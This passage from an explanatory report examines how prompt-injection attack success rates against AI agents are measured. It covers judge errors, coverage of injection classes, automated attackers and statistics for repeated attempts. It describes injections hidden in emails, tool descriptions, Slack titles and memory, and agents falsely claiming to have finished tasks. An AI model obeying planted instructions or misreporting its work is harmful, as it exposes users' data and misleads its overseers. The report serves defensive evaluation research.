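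The published success rates come from the state checks, but the judge's false alarms may still have affected them, because a search stopped once the judge's average score was high enough. Some searches may have stopped at a failed attack a few rounds before they would have found a working one. Hofer and colleagues expect a better-calibrated judge to make the attacks stronger.

### How 5 per cent becomes 17 per cent

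Suppose a scanner makes 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed, a true ASR of 5 per cent. Its judge has full recall and a precision of 29.4 per cent, as on GPT-5. The judge flags all 50 real successes, which make up 29.4 per cent of its flags, so it flags 50 ÷ 0.294, or about 170, attempts in total. The scanner therefore reports an ASR of about 17 per cent, although about 120 of the 170 flagged attempts failed.

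The false alarms also hide improvement. The judge has flagged 120 of 950 failed attacks, or about 12.6 per cent. Suppose the provider halves the real success rate, so that 25 of the next 1,000 attempts succeed. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it will flag those 25 plus about 123 of the 975 failures. The reported ASR falls from 17 to about 15 per cent, and the developer may conclude that the update hardly helped. Even a model that resisted every attack would have a reported ASR of nearly 13 per cent.

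A judge that saw the whole run, including its end, should make fewer of these mistakes, but more context may not be enough. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when the environment shows they have not. Its tests included no injections. In some customer-service settings, nearly half of the failed tasks ended with such a claim. Five judges tried to detect the false claims under several sets of instructions. In the customer-service tests, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and giving a judge the full task specification did not raise its score above 0.65. Simple classifiers based on word statistics reached 0.83. A judge that believes an agent's false claim to have finished an ordinary task may also believe its false claim to have followed an injected instruction, such as forwarding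 an email.

### Questions that still need a judge

A scanner has little reason to use a judge when a state check or an exact comparison can answer the question. But those methods can't answer some questions, such as whether the final reply would reveal the attack to the employee. The assistant could mention the forwarded copy openly, refer to it vaguely as "other correspondence", or leave it out, and no list of words covers all the possibilities.

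In the competition behind IPI Arena, Dziemian and colleagues used a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge scored attacks from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria per scenario, always including concealment, and an attack succeeded only if every score exceeded 7. The organisers chose this threshold from their experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold could have changed the number of successful attacks even if the agents had behaved the same way. Garak's agent_breaker has a similar setting, a confidence cut-off that defaults to 0.7 and that the tester can change.

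The organisers also removed the attack text from the transcript before the judge read it. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided judges in AgentDojo because they worried that an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. Removing the attack text reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because the agent's reply may repeat parts of the attack. In agent_breaker, the judge receives both the attack and the reply.

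Judges are also needed when the harm lies in text that the agent writes. In 38 of Zhang and colleagues' 90 cases, the attack is meant to change text such as the body of an email or a note on a dispute. A program extracts that text, and the judge answers the same yes-or-no question about it three times, with the majority answer deciding the result. The judge receives nothing else from the run, so the agent's account of its own actions can't affect the verdict. For the supplier's email, a program could find every message sent to the outside address, and a judge would be needed only to decide whether a paraphrase had revealed the confidential part.

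*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate Android apps, uses a judge only for runs that a program can't settle by inspecting the final state, such as those in which an agent began a risky action but did not finish it. This leaves few enough judged runs for a person to review a large share of them.

### Checking a judge with human labels

A person reviewed 76 of those unsettled MobileWorldSafety runs and agreed with the judge on 70. Most of the six disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injected text before it stopped. There was no consistent disagreement about whether an agent that had read it went on to start a risky action, which matters more to a developer.

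Zhang and colleagues had people label 89 runs for whether the user's task was completed and whether the attack succeeded. The labels matched the automatic scores in 173 of 178 judgements. Many of those scores came from ordinary code rather than the judge, so the result supports the scoring system as a whole but doesn't show how accurate the judge is on its own.

The choice of runs to label matters as much as the number. If 5 per cent of attacks succeed, a random sample of 100 will contain about five successes, too few to estimate how often the judge misses one. Zhang and colleagues sampled separately from the runs that the system had scored as successes and those it had scored as failures. They also spread the sample across cases and models.

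With separate samples, a tester can also correct the reported ASR:

true ASR ≈ (share flagged × share of flags that are real) + (share not flagged × share of those that are real)

In the earlier example, the judge flagged 17 per cent of attempts and 29.4 per cent of the flags were correct, which gives the true success rate of 5 per cent if the judge missed no successes. If a reviewer also checked the unflagged attempts and found one real success in every 100, these would add 0.83 percentage points and raise the estimate to about 5.8 per cent. The correction holds only for the target and attacks that the sample came from, as the difference between the judge's errors on Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 shows.

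The reviewer should label each run before seeing the judge's verdict and should have access to the tool calls and the final state. An agent's reply that fools the judge will also fool a reviewer who reads nothing else.

Human annotators sometimes disagree. When two of them reviewed the 111 cases that Zhang and colleagues first designed, they agreed only 84.7 per cent of the time on whether the user's request settled which source should decide the disputed point. The researchers revised or discarded the doubtful cases and kept 90. Erez and colleagues suggest a similar remedy when every evaluator does badly on a category, as happened with controversial topics, because the definition of success may be unclear and a better evaluator would not fix that.

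## How many kinds of injection does a scan cover?

Even a perfect evaluator can judge only the attacks the scanner sends. If those attacks are all similar, a low success rate is evidence that the target resists that kind of attack, but little evidence that it resists others. Some researchers therefore report coverage alongside the success rate. Coverage can mean the share of a stated list of injection classes that a scan tried, or the share in which it found a success. The difference matters most for a robust target, where a scan could try every class and succeed in none, giving 100% coverage by the first definition and 0% by the second.

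### Place of entry, goal and construction

The planted passage in the supplier's email has a place of entry (the body of an email), a goal (a copy sent to an outside address) and a construction (how the text is written to get the model to comply). An attacker can change any of these without changing the other two. For example, the attacker could put the request in a calendar invitation, ask the assistant to delete invoices instead, or rewrite the request as a bare command or a fake notice from the application.

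Suppose three scanners each send 20 attacks to the email assistant, and each scanner varies only one of the three.

| What the scan varies | Places of entry | Goals | Constructions | A weakness it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 1 | 20 | 1 | The assistant ignores bare commands but obeys text that imitates a tool's output |
| The construction | 1 | 1 | 20 | The assistant never forwards mail to strangers but will delete it |
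| The place of entry | 20 | 1 | 1 | The assistant resists this wording everywhere but gives in to a more persuasive one |

Adding another thousand attacks of the same kind to any of these scans would not reveal the weakness in the last column.

### PIATLAS, a list of constructions

Measuring a scanner's coverage requires a list of injection types. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, published PIATLAS, which classifies injections only by how they are constructed. They asked what else in the text an attacker can change if the request itself stays fixed. In their simplified account, a model makes six decisions about an instruction. It reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks the instruction against those it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in its situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the injected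 text, and PIATLAS has one class for each part. The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Their scanner, AutoPI, uses a version with 132 sub-techniques.

Damianakis and Psounis then labelled thousands of public attack templates, the reusable text that surrounds an attacker's goal. The last three columns show the share of templates that use each class, and one template can use several classes.

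| Class | What the attacker changes | AgentDojo | 13 benchmarks together | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 94% | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily an inspector can read the text | 8% | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 89% | 29% | 67% |
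| Scenario framing | The role or situation in which the model judges the request | 0% | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 0% | 8% | 12% |

AgentDojo has no templates in two of the six classes. The size of a collection is a poor guide to its variety. Agent Security Bench contributed 2,000 templates, but they repeat the same 400 tool names in a few different wrappers and cover only two classes. The 20 templates from Greshake and colleagues cover all six.

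In LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant protected by several defences, participants used obfuscation about 13 times as often as the benchmarks do. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks neglect the constructions attackers turn to when they face a live defence. These figures count attempts, and only about 2 per cent of the distinct submissions in that competition and one other achieved their goal. Some of the defences were filters that inspect text, which gave participants an obvious reason to disguise theirs, so a target without such filters might attract a different mix of attacks.

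Six classes may not be the right number, and Damianakis and Psounis call it a heuristic. They tested it against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. About half fitted at least one PIATLAS class, the rest concerned something other than construction, and none required a seventh class. They sorted the categories themselves, so an outsider might have found one that did. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the templates, and its labels closely matched one researcher's on a sample of 300. No second person labelled the sample, but a few disagreements could hardly explain a gap as large as the one between 5 and 69 per cent.

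### AutoPI's broad and narrow searches

In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis used AutoPI to compare a broad search strategy, aimed at variety, with a narrow one, aimed at success. In the broad strategy, an attacker model writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, then reworks each failure up to three times. The narrow strategy starts from AgentDojo's standard static attack and repeatedly rewrites it. Both strategies stop attacking a scenario as soon as one attack succeeds.

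The table shows results against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. PIMiner is a rival attacker that builds a library of strategies in advance. Coverage here counts the techniques that succeeded at least once.

| Attacker | Most attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded (of 34) | Sub-techniques that succeeded (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard static attack | 1 | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
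| AutoPI, broad | 529 | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, narrow | 601 | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 | 48 |
| Yin and colleagues' trained attacker | 100 | 87.4% | 21 | 38 |

Yin and colleagues' attacker broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's broad strategy but found ten fewer working techniques. More than 99 per cent of its successes used a single technique. If a provider trained its model to resist that technique, this attacker's success rate might fall sharply while many other weaknesses remained.

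The narrow strategy made more attempts than the broad one, but it also led when the two were compared after 529 attempts each, with a rate of 67.0 per cent against 42.9 per cent. The narrow strategy had found all 20 of its techniques by the hundredth attempt, and 99 per cent of its successes kept at least one technique from the original attack. The broad strategy had found 24 techniques by then and continued to find new ones.

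A narrow search needs a good starting point. AgentDojo's standard attack was written for AgentDojo, and it broke none of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena when AutoPI reused it there. With 529 attempts each, the narrow strategy broke 12 of those scenarios and the broad strategy broke 14. The difference is small, but it suggests that a tester facing an unfamiliar application may lose little by searching broadly.

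### Was the coverage result circular?

AutoPI generates its attacks from the PIATLAS list, and its coverage is measured against the same list, so it has an advantage over attackers that weren't given it. Damianakis and Psounis took several steps to check how much of the result this advantage explains.

Every attacker's successful injections went through the same labelling procedure. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each one in three separate calls, working from the text alone, without being told which attacker had written it or which sub-technique AutoPI had intended. A label counted if at least two of the three calls assigned it. This procedure prevents AutoPI from getting credit for a technique merely because it asked for one. The provider's safety filter blocked some of the calls, so the count leaves out about 10 per cent of the scenarios that PIMiner broke and 5 per cent of those that Yin and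 colleagues' attacker broke. The missing texts could have added a technique or two to those two attackers' totals.

An attacker with more successes also has more chances to show a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's broad strategy averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4, Yin and colleagues' attacker 16.5 and the narrow strategy 14.9. The broad strategy still led PIMiner, but by much less than the 31 to 22 before sampling.

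Both of those checks use PIATLAS labels, but a third uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that software can measure how far apart they are. The researchers first masked the attacker's goal in each injection so that two attacks wouldn't look different only because they asked for different things. Across all scenarios, AutoPI's broad strategy and PIMiner scored about the same with one embedding model, and PIMiner scored higher with another. When the researchers left out the scenarios that the standard static attack had already broken, AutoPI scored higher with both models.

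Embeddings are an imperfect measure of variety here. When Damianakis and Psounis grouped their templates with one of the same embedding models, templates from different benchmarks almost never fell into the same group, even if they used identical techniques. The groupings evidently reflect a benchmark's writing style as well as how the templates are constructed. On the whole, the evidence supports the claim that AutoPI finds more varied attacks than Yin and colleagues' attacker, but its advantage over PIMiner is less certain.

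### What a missing success means

Against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI's broad strategy never succeeded with three of the 34 techniques. Each of the three worked for at least one of the other attackers, which were PIMiner, Yin and colleagues' attacker, and AutoDojo. AutoPI's failures therefore don't show that the model resists those techniques.

Some of the gaps arise because AutoPI stops at the first success in a scenario, so it tries techniques late in its order, including most obfuscation, less often. The attacker model also doesn't always use the requested technique. Of the first-round injections that succeeded, only 73 per cent contained the intended sub-technique. On IPI Arena, the attacker model produced no usable text for 24 per cent of the broad strategy's attempts because it refused some of the goals. A scanner that marks a class as "tried" whenever it requests an attack would overstate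 its coverage in all these cases.

Coverage counted from successful injections hardly measures variety when the target is very robust. Damianakis and Psounis tested 97 AgentDojo scenarios on Anthropic's hosted model Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI's broad strategy succeeded in six, PIMiner and Yin and colleagues' attacker in five each, and the standard static attack alone in four. In their summary, they credit AutoPI with 25 to 400 per cent higher class coverage than its rivals on this model. Those percentages compare five classes with four, two and one. Each attacker had only about half a dozen successes, and AutoDojo's four all used the same text.

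The number of techniques an attacker puts in each injection can also distort small samples. On IPI Arena, PIMiner used about five techniques per injection and AutoPI used fewer than two. As a result, samples of eight successful injections covered an average of 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI's broad strategy, whereas on AgentDojo AutoPI's broad strategy covered more than PIMiner.

### More working attacks, worse training data

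Providers train their models on the attacks that a scanner finds, so a lack of variety in those attacks can affect the next model as well as the test. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training data. Both learn to write injections through reinforcement learning.

The researchers ran both attackers on 560 scenarios from AgentDyn and saved every injection that worked. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75 per cent of the scenarios and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of the model to resist one collection or the other, and tested them on 40 selected pairs of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo, ten from each suite. They used three kinds of attack that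 were not part of the training, one static and two adaptive, and reported the highest of the three success rates.

By that measure, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. Attacks succeeded on 47.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 27.5 per cent for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy correct actions, and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

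| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

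PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in every set-up except supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B. But three of the four differences were only one or two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The two Llama comparisons are also little help in judging the effect of collection size, because PISmith had found 1,783 attacks on that model and RL-Hammer 1,671. The collections differed greatly in size only for Qwen3-4B, where PISmith's attacks gave the worse result with one training method and the better result with the other.

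So the argument depends heavily on a gap of eight tasks in one set-up, and part of that gap may have another cause. When no attack was present, the model trained on RL-Hammer's collection completed 54.6 per cent of AgentDojo's user tasks, and the one trained on PISmith's completed 60.8 per cent. A model that completes fewer tasks in general may also complete fewer of the attacker's. The experiment shows that a larger collection of working attacks need not protect a model better. It doesn't show that larger collections usually do worse, or that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training.

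He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies. Each had some incentive to vary the text of its output, but not the strategy behind it. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker could satisfy such an incentive by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test the suspicion, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each collection and measured how well those strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising after about the first fifth of training. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, which rewards an attacker for successes that its earlier strategies can't explain, reached about 0.60. These results are consistent with the suspicion but don't prove it, because the unfamiliar attacks all came from one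 family and the scores therefore measure progress towards that family more than variety in general.

Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded between 0 and 10 per cent of the time against models trained with the full PIPETTE system. PIPETTE also changes how the model trains on the attacks, so that figure alone can't show how much the greater variety of attacks helped. Other evidence also suggests that variety helps. Damianakis and Psounis cite a separate study in which the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent after researchers added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training.

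### Counting vulnerabilities instead of attacks

PIATLAS covers only construction. ASPIRE (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a scanner developed mainly at Google, covers all three axes. It counts "unique vulnerabilities", each a distinct combination of consequence (goal), injection method (construction) and environment (place of entry) in which at least one test succeeded. Fifty successful rewordings of one attack in one kind of document would add one to the count.

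ASPIRE uses two language-model "experts" to plan its tests. One looks for new weaknesses, and the other confirms and extends those that look promising. The researchers ran each expert alone and then both together against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Version of ASPIRE | Share of tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
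| Both experts | 52.4% | 96 |

Of the first two versions, the one with the higher success rate found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other.

The diversity results also show that varied methods don't guarantee varied consequences. Across four attacker models, ASPIRE's methods of disguise were about equally varied, scoring 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means a perfectly even spread. Scores for the diversity of consequences ranged more widely, from 0.59 to 0.90. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest on consequences because it mostly achieved the same few harms, even though it used as many kinds of disguise as the other models.

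The count of 96 depends on how finely ASPIRE divides its categories. It takes some methods from a list of common tactics and generates others for each target, so splitting one method into two could raise the total without revealing anything new. ASPIRE's success rate is also hard to compare with those of other tools. Three of them succeeded in less than 1 per cent of their attempts, but they had to work with fixed user tasks. ASPIRE chooses its own goals and writes a user request that will lead the agent to the planted text. That freedom is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but it makes attacks more likely to succeed.

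ASPIRE does find injection points that fixed scenarios leave out. In one test, He and colleagues found that hostile text in the title of a Slack channel with no messages led the agent to invite outsiders to the workspace.

Defences can also rank differently by success rate than by the share of unique vulnerabilities they eliminate. PI-Guard, a filter that looks for injections, lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4 to 42.0 per cent, and MELON, another defence, only to 51.0. But Damianakis and Psounis cite further ASPIRE results in which MELON eliminated 18.8 per cent of the unique vulnerabilities and PI-Guard 12.5 per cent. Neither reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

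### Breadth can come at the cost of depth

A broad search may include a technique without testing it thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. A general adaptive attacker, given 150 attempts at each of a set of tool-use scenarios, succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40 per cent of them. An attacker restricted to one form of structural spoofing succeeded in 64 per cent of the same scenarios, even though the general attacker was free to use that technique too.

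A scan could therefore record a success in every PIATLAS class and still badly underestimate how vulnerable a target is to one of them. To detect this, a tester would need to measure the success rate for each class separately, using an attacker that concentrates on that class.

Google DeepMind has apparently adjusted its methods to encourage variety. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the company tests Gemini 4 with an attacker that it rewards for finding new ways to manipulate the model, not for new wordings. They also cite a concern from an earlier account of the company's Gemini testing, by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), that a model trained on handwritten attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones.

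### Conversations, images, tool descriptions and memory

An attacker can spread an injection over several turns, put it in an image or a tool's description, or store it in the agent's memory. PIATLAS treats these as forms of delivery and deliberately leaves them out, so a scanner could succeed with all 34 techniques without testing any form of delivery. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 real incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026 and found that none needed more than three classes of construction. In many of them, the decisive trick was in the delivery, such as text that the model could read but a person looking at the page could not.

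Most of the tests described so far confine each attack to a single turn, task or conversation, so they provide little evidence about multi-turn attacks. PyRIT can attack over a long conversation, but the attacker usually plays the user. An attack by an outsider who sends the assistant a series of emails over a week would require a different kind of test.

IPI Arena covers images to some extent, through computer-use scenarios that rely on screenshots. AutoPI uses only text attacks. PIATLAS classifies a readable instruction in a picture by its words, and excludes images altered to affect the model without containing a readable instruction. Text-only tests can't show whether a model that ignores an instruction in an email would also ignore it in a photograph of a letter.

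Tool descriptions are a more worrying omission, because providers place them in the same part of the prompt as the developer's own instructions. An application may get its descriptions from outside companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Chu describes how a malicious MCP server could hide instructions in a description and steal data while looking like an ordinary tool provider. The survey found seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent put their attacks in what tools return, so a good score on either is no evidence that a model resists attacks in tool descriptions.

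Stored memory is hard to test because a false memory planted today may do no harm until an unrelated task weeks later. Chu's survey found no benchmark that tested attacks across sessions, although individual attacks have worked. For example, MINJA inserted false memories 98.2 per cent of the time using only ordinary queries. ASPIRE comes closer than most scanners because it looks for lasting changes, and it got an agent to register an attacker's access key in a GitHub account. However, the agent carried out that planted instruction immediately rather than in a later session. Chu's search ended in April 2026, so newer benchmarks may test attacks across sessions.

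## What does a success rate say about a hosted model?

An attack success rate of 5 per cent can mean that one attempt in 20 works, or that an attacker can break one scenario in 20 by trying repeatedly. Researchers and providers publish both kinds of figure, often under the same name.

### Four formulas

Per-attempt ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

ASR@k = scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds ÷ all scenarios

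Benign utility = legitimate tasks completed with no attack present ÷ all legitimate tasks tried

Utility under attack = runs in which the target completes the user's task despite an attack ÷ all runs with an attack

Papers use different names for these measures. Hofer and colleagues use "ASR" for the per-attempt rate and call the second measure Success@N. Damianakis and Psounis use "ASR" only for the share of scenarios broken within the attacker's whole budget, which can be hundreds of attempts. Their 42.9 per cent for AutoPI's broad strategy is therefore a different quantity from Hofer and colleagues' 4.7 per cent for GPT-5, and the models also differ.

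The two utility measures show how much useful work is lost when a defence lowers the success rate. Damianakis and Psounis took one working injection for each of 670 AgentDojo scenarios that AutoPI had broken, and replayed it against the same model with each of three published defences. In the 351 scenarios that all three defences support, between 2.6 and 8.3 per cent of the injections worked again. But the defences also lowered benign utility by 18 to 32 percentage points, and an agent that completes fewer tasks overall will probably complete fewer of the attacker's. The replayed injections had not been adapted to the defences, so an attacker who did adapt them would probably succeed more often.

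Benign utility and utility under attack can differ even if the attacks have no effect, because the two averages can weight tasks differently. In AgentDojo, benign utility is averaged over 97 user tasks, 41 per cent of which belong to the office workspace suite. Utility under attack is averaged over 949 pairs of user and injection tasks, 59 per cent of which belong to that suite. If an agent is worse at office tasks, its utility will therefore appear to fall under attack. Comparing the two measures within each suite avoids most of this problem.

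### Two models with the same 5 per cent

Two hypothetical models, each tested on the same 100 scenarios, can both have a per-attempt attack success rate (ASR) of 5 per cent but behave differently. Model A obeys the injection on every attempt in five scenarios and never in the other 95. Model B has a 5 per cent chance of obeying it on each attempt, whatever the scenario.

| Attempts per scenario | ASR@k, model A | ASR@k, model B |
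|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% |

For model B, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the attacker breaks about 64 per cent of the scenarios. If each attempt on scenario i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ, the expected ASR@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. For a given per-attempt ASR, this average is highest when every scenario is equally vulnerable, as with model B, and lowest when attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, as with model A. Any model with a per-attempt ASR of 5 per cent would therefore have an expected ASR@20 between 5 and 64 per cent.

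The two models need different remedies. Blocking a sender after two suspicious emails would protect users of model B from most persistent attackers, but it wouldn't protect users of model A, because any attack that can work on model A works the first time. Model A's developer should find out what the five scenarios have in common. If all five involve forwarding mail, for example, a confirmation prompt on the forwarding tool might be enough.

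Attackers can break every agent in a test even when few of their attempts succeed. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long public contest in which people made more than 2 million attempts to get AI agents to violate their policies. About 60,000 attempts succeeded, roughly 3 per cent, yet participants broke every agent. The policies covered more than tool calls, but injections could likewise break every agent at a low success rate per attempt.

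### How Hofer and colleagues counted attempts

Hofer and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on GPT-5 that had similar attack success rates, but their successes were spread differently across the 80 task pairs. The single-task attacks had a success rate of 4.5 per cent and broke about 11 pairs, while the universal attacks had a rate of 4.7 per cent and broke 24 pairs (30 per cent).

In the second measure, Success@4, an "attempt" almost certainly means one optimisation run together with its six tests. Each pair had four of these attempts, so it counts as broken if any of 24 runs of the target succeeded. An attempt can't be a single run of the target, because at a success rate of 4.7 per cent, four runs would average 0.19 successes per pair and could break at most about 19 per cent of the pairs.

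On that reading, the universal attacks succeeded in about one in six runs on the pairs they broke, and the single-task attacks in about one in three. If all 80 pairs had been equally vulnerable and the runs independent, each type of attack would have broken about two-thirds of the pairs within 24 runs. GPT-5 was therefore closer to model A than to model B, especially under the single-task attacks.

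The count of 24 also matters for comparisons with other research, because anyone who mistook the 30 per cent for an ASR@4 would be comparing 24 runs with another scanner's four.

### Six broken scenarios against five

In Damianakis and Psounis's test of Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's broad strategy broke six of the 97 scenarios and its two closest rivals broke five each. AutoDojo ran on only 57 of the scenarios and broke four, where AutoPI broke six. The abstract describes these results as a success rate 20 to 50 per cent higher than the rivals'.

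A confidence interval shows how much such counts could vary by chance. The Wilson interval suits small counts, because it never extends below zero and still gives a sensible range when an attacker breaks nothing. For an observed share p in n scenarios, its 95 per cent limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Broken scenarios | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
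|---|---|---|
| 6 of 97 | 6.2% | 2.9% to 12.8% |
| 5 of 97 | 5.2% | 2.2% to 11.5% |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the counts don't show which attacker is stronger. A paired comparison on the same scenarios can sometimes detect a difference even when intervals overlap, but a lead of one scenario is consistent with chance however many scenarios both attackers broke. A tester with separate samples would need roughly 8,000 scenarios for each attacker to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 5.2 and 6.2 per cent.

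More attempts on the same scenarios would not narrow these intervals. AutoPI's broad strategy made about 44,500 attempts on Haiku 5.5, but they covered only 97 scenarios. The first attempt in each scenario was AgentDojo's standard static attack, which succeeded in four. The later attempts succeeded in two more.

Treating repeated runs as independent evidence can make a result look much more precise than it is. Hofer and colleagues made 1,920 runs of single-task attacks on GPT-5, 24 for each of 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. If all the runs were independent, the standard margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points either way. But runs on the same pair are much more alike than runs on different pairs, and all the successes came from 11 pairs, so the margin is at least 2.5 points. Even that is optimistic, because the pairs reuse the same 20 user tasks and 16 attacker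 goals.

An interval also applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test, and it doesn't account for evaluator error.

### The attempt budget and the attacker's knowledge

The US government's agent-hijacking tests of January 2025 showed early on how much a success rate depends on the attacker. Staff at CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new attack that red-teamers developed for the model succeeded 81 per cent of the time. In a separate test, repeating the attacks up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them, so some scenarios resisted repeated attacks.

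A static test usually allows one attempt by an attacker who knows nothing about the target's responses, while an adaptive test may allow hundreds of attempts by an attacker who learns from each one. If the success rate is 2 per cent in a static test and 40 per cent in an adaptive one, the gap could come from better attacks, more attempts, more information or a weaker target, and nobody can tell which without knowing the conditions of both tests.

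Giving two attackers the same number of attempts isn't always a fair comparison, because one attacker may use far more compute per attempt. PIMiner's attacker model writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt, and Damianakis and Psounis found that 100 AutoPI attempts can use less compute than ten of PIMiner's. They therefore also compared attackers at equal compute, including any training. These are the results on AgentDojo with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

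| Attacker | Scenarios broken at the first attempt | Scenarios broken within the same computing budget | Attempts per scenario within that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' trained attacker | 42.6% | 84.1% | 41 |
| PIMiner | 31.9% | 57.3% | 32 |
| AutoPI, narrow | 10.4% | 68.2% | 601 |

PIMiner succeeds far more often than AutoPI on the first attempt, but less often at equal cost. Which comparison matters depends on the attacker a developer is worried about. If the attacker can send a victim only one email, the first-attempt rate is the relevant one.

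The attackers also start with different information. PIMiner had prepared its strategies on AgentDojo with this same target, and Yin and colleagues had trained theirs on a related test environment. AutoPI had no training, but its attacker model is given the user's task, the attacker's goal and the result of AgentDojo's own check on whether the attack worked. After every failure, it can also read the tool calls and replies. The sender of a poisoned email would usually have none of this information.

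Hofer and colleagues separate an attacker's access to the model from knowledge of the particular user and task. An attacker can have one without the other. An outsider might rent the same hosted model and study it for weeks without learning what an employee will ask it to do tomorrow, and a colleague might know the employee's tasks but have no technical skill.

A success rate also has a ceiling, because some goals are too hard for the target. Damianakis and Psounis estimated this ceiling by giving the target each goal directly up to 50 times, but most studies do not report one. If the target can achieve only half the goals, an ASR of 40 per cent is four-fifths of the highest possible rate.

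### Reading the providers' system cards

Providers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The cards now often give success rates at several attempt budgets, so readers can check whether a model is more like model A or model B. The last column of the table below shows what ASR@k would have been if every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts had been independent.

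| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If every scenario were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | About 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Each model's rate rises steeply with more attempts but stays below the last column, so some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The comparison is rough, because the repeated attempts may use different attacks or build on earlier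 ones.

The same model can have very different success rates. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 0.5 per cent of all attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, including attempts by beginners. The Decoder reports 4.7 per cent for a single "very strong" attack on the same model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, while an attacker with 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeds 20 per cent of the time. These figures could all be correct, but a developer who quoted only the lowest would badly understate what a persistent attacker could do.

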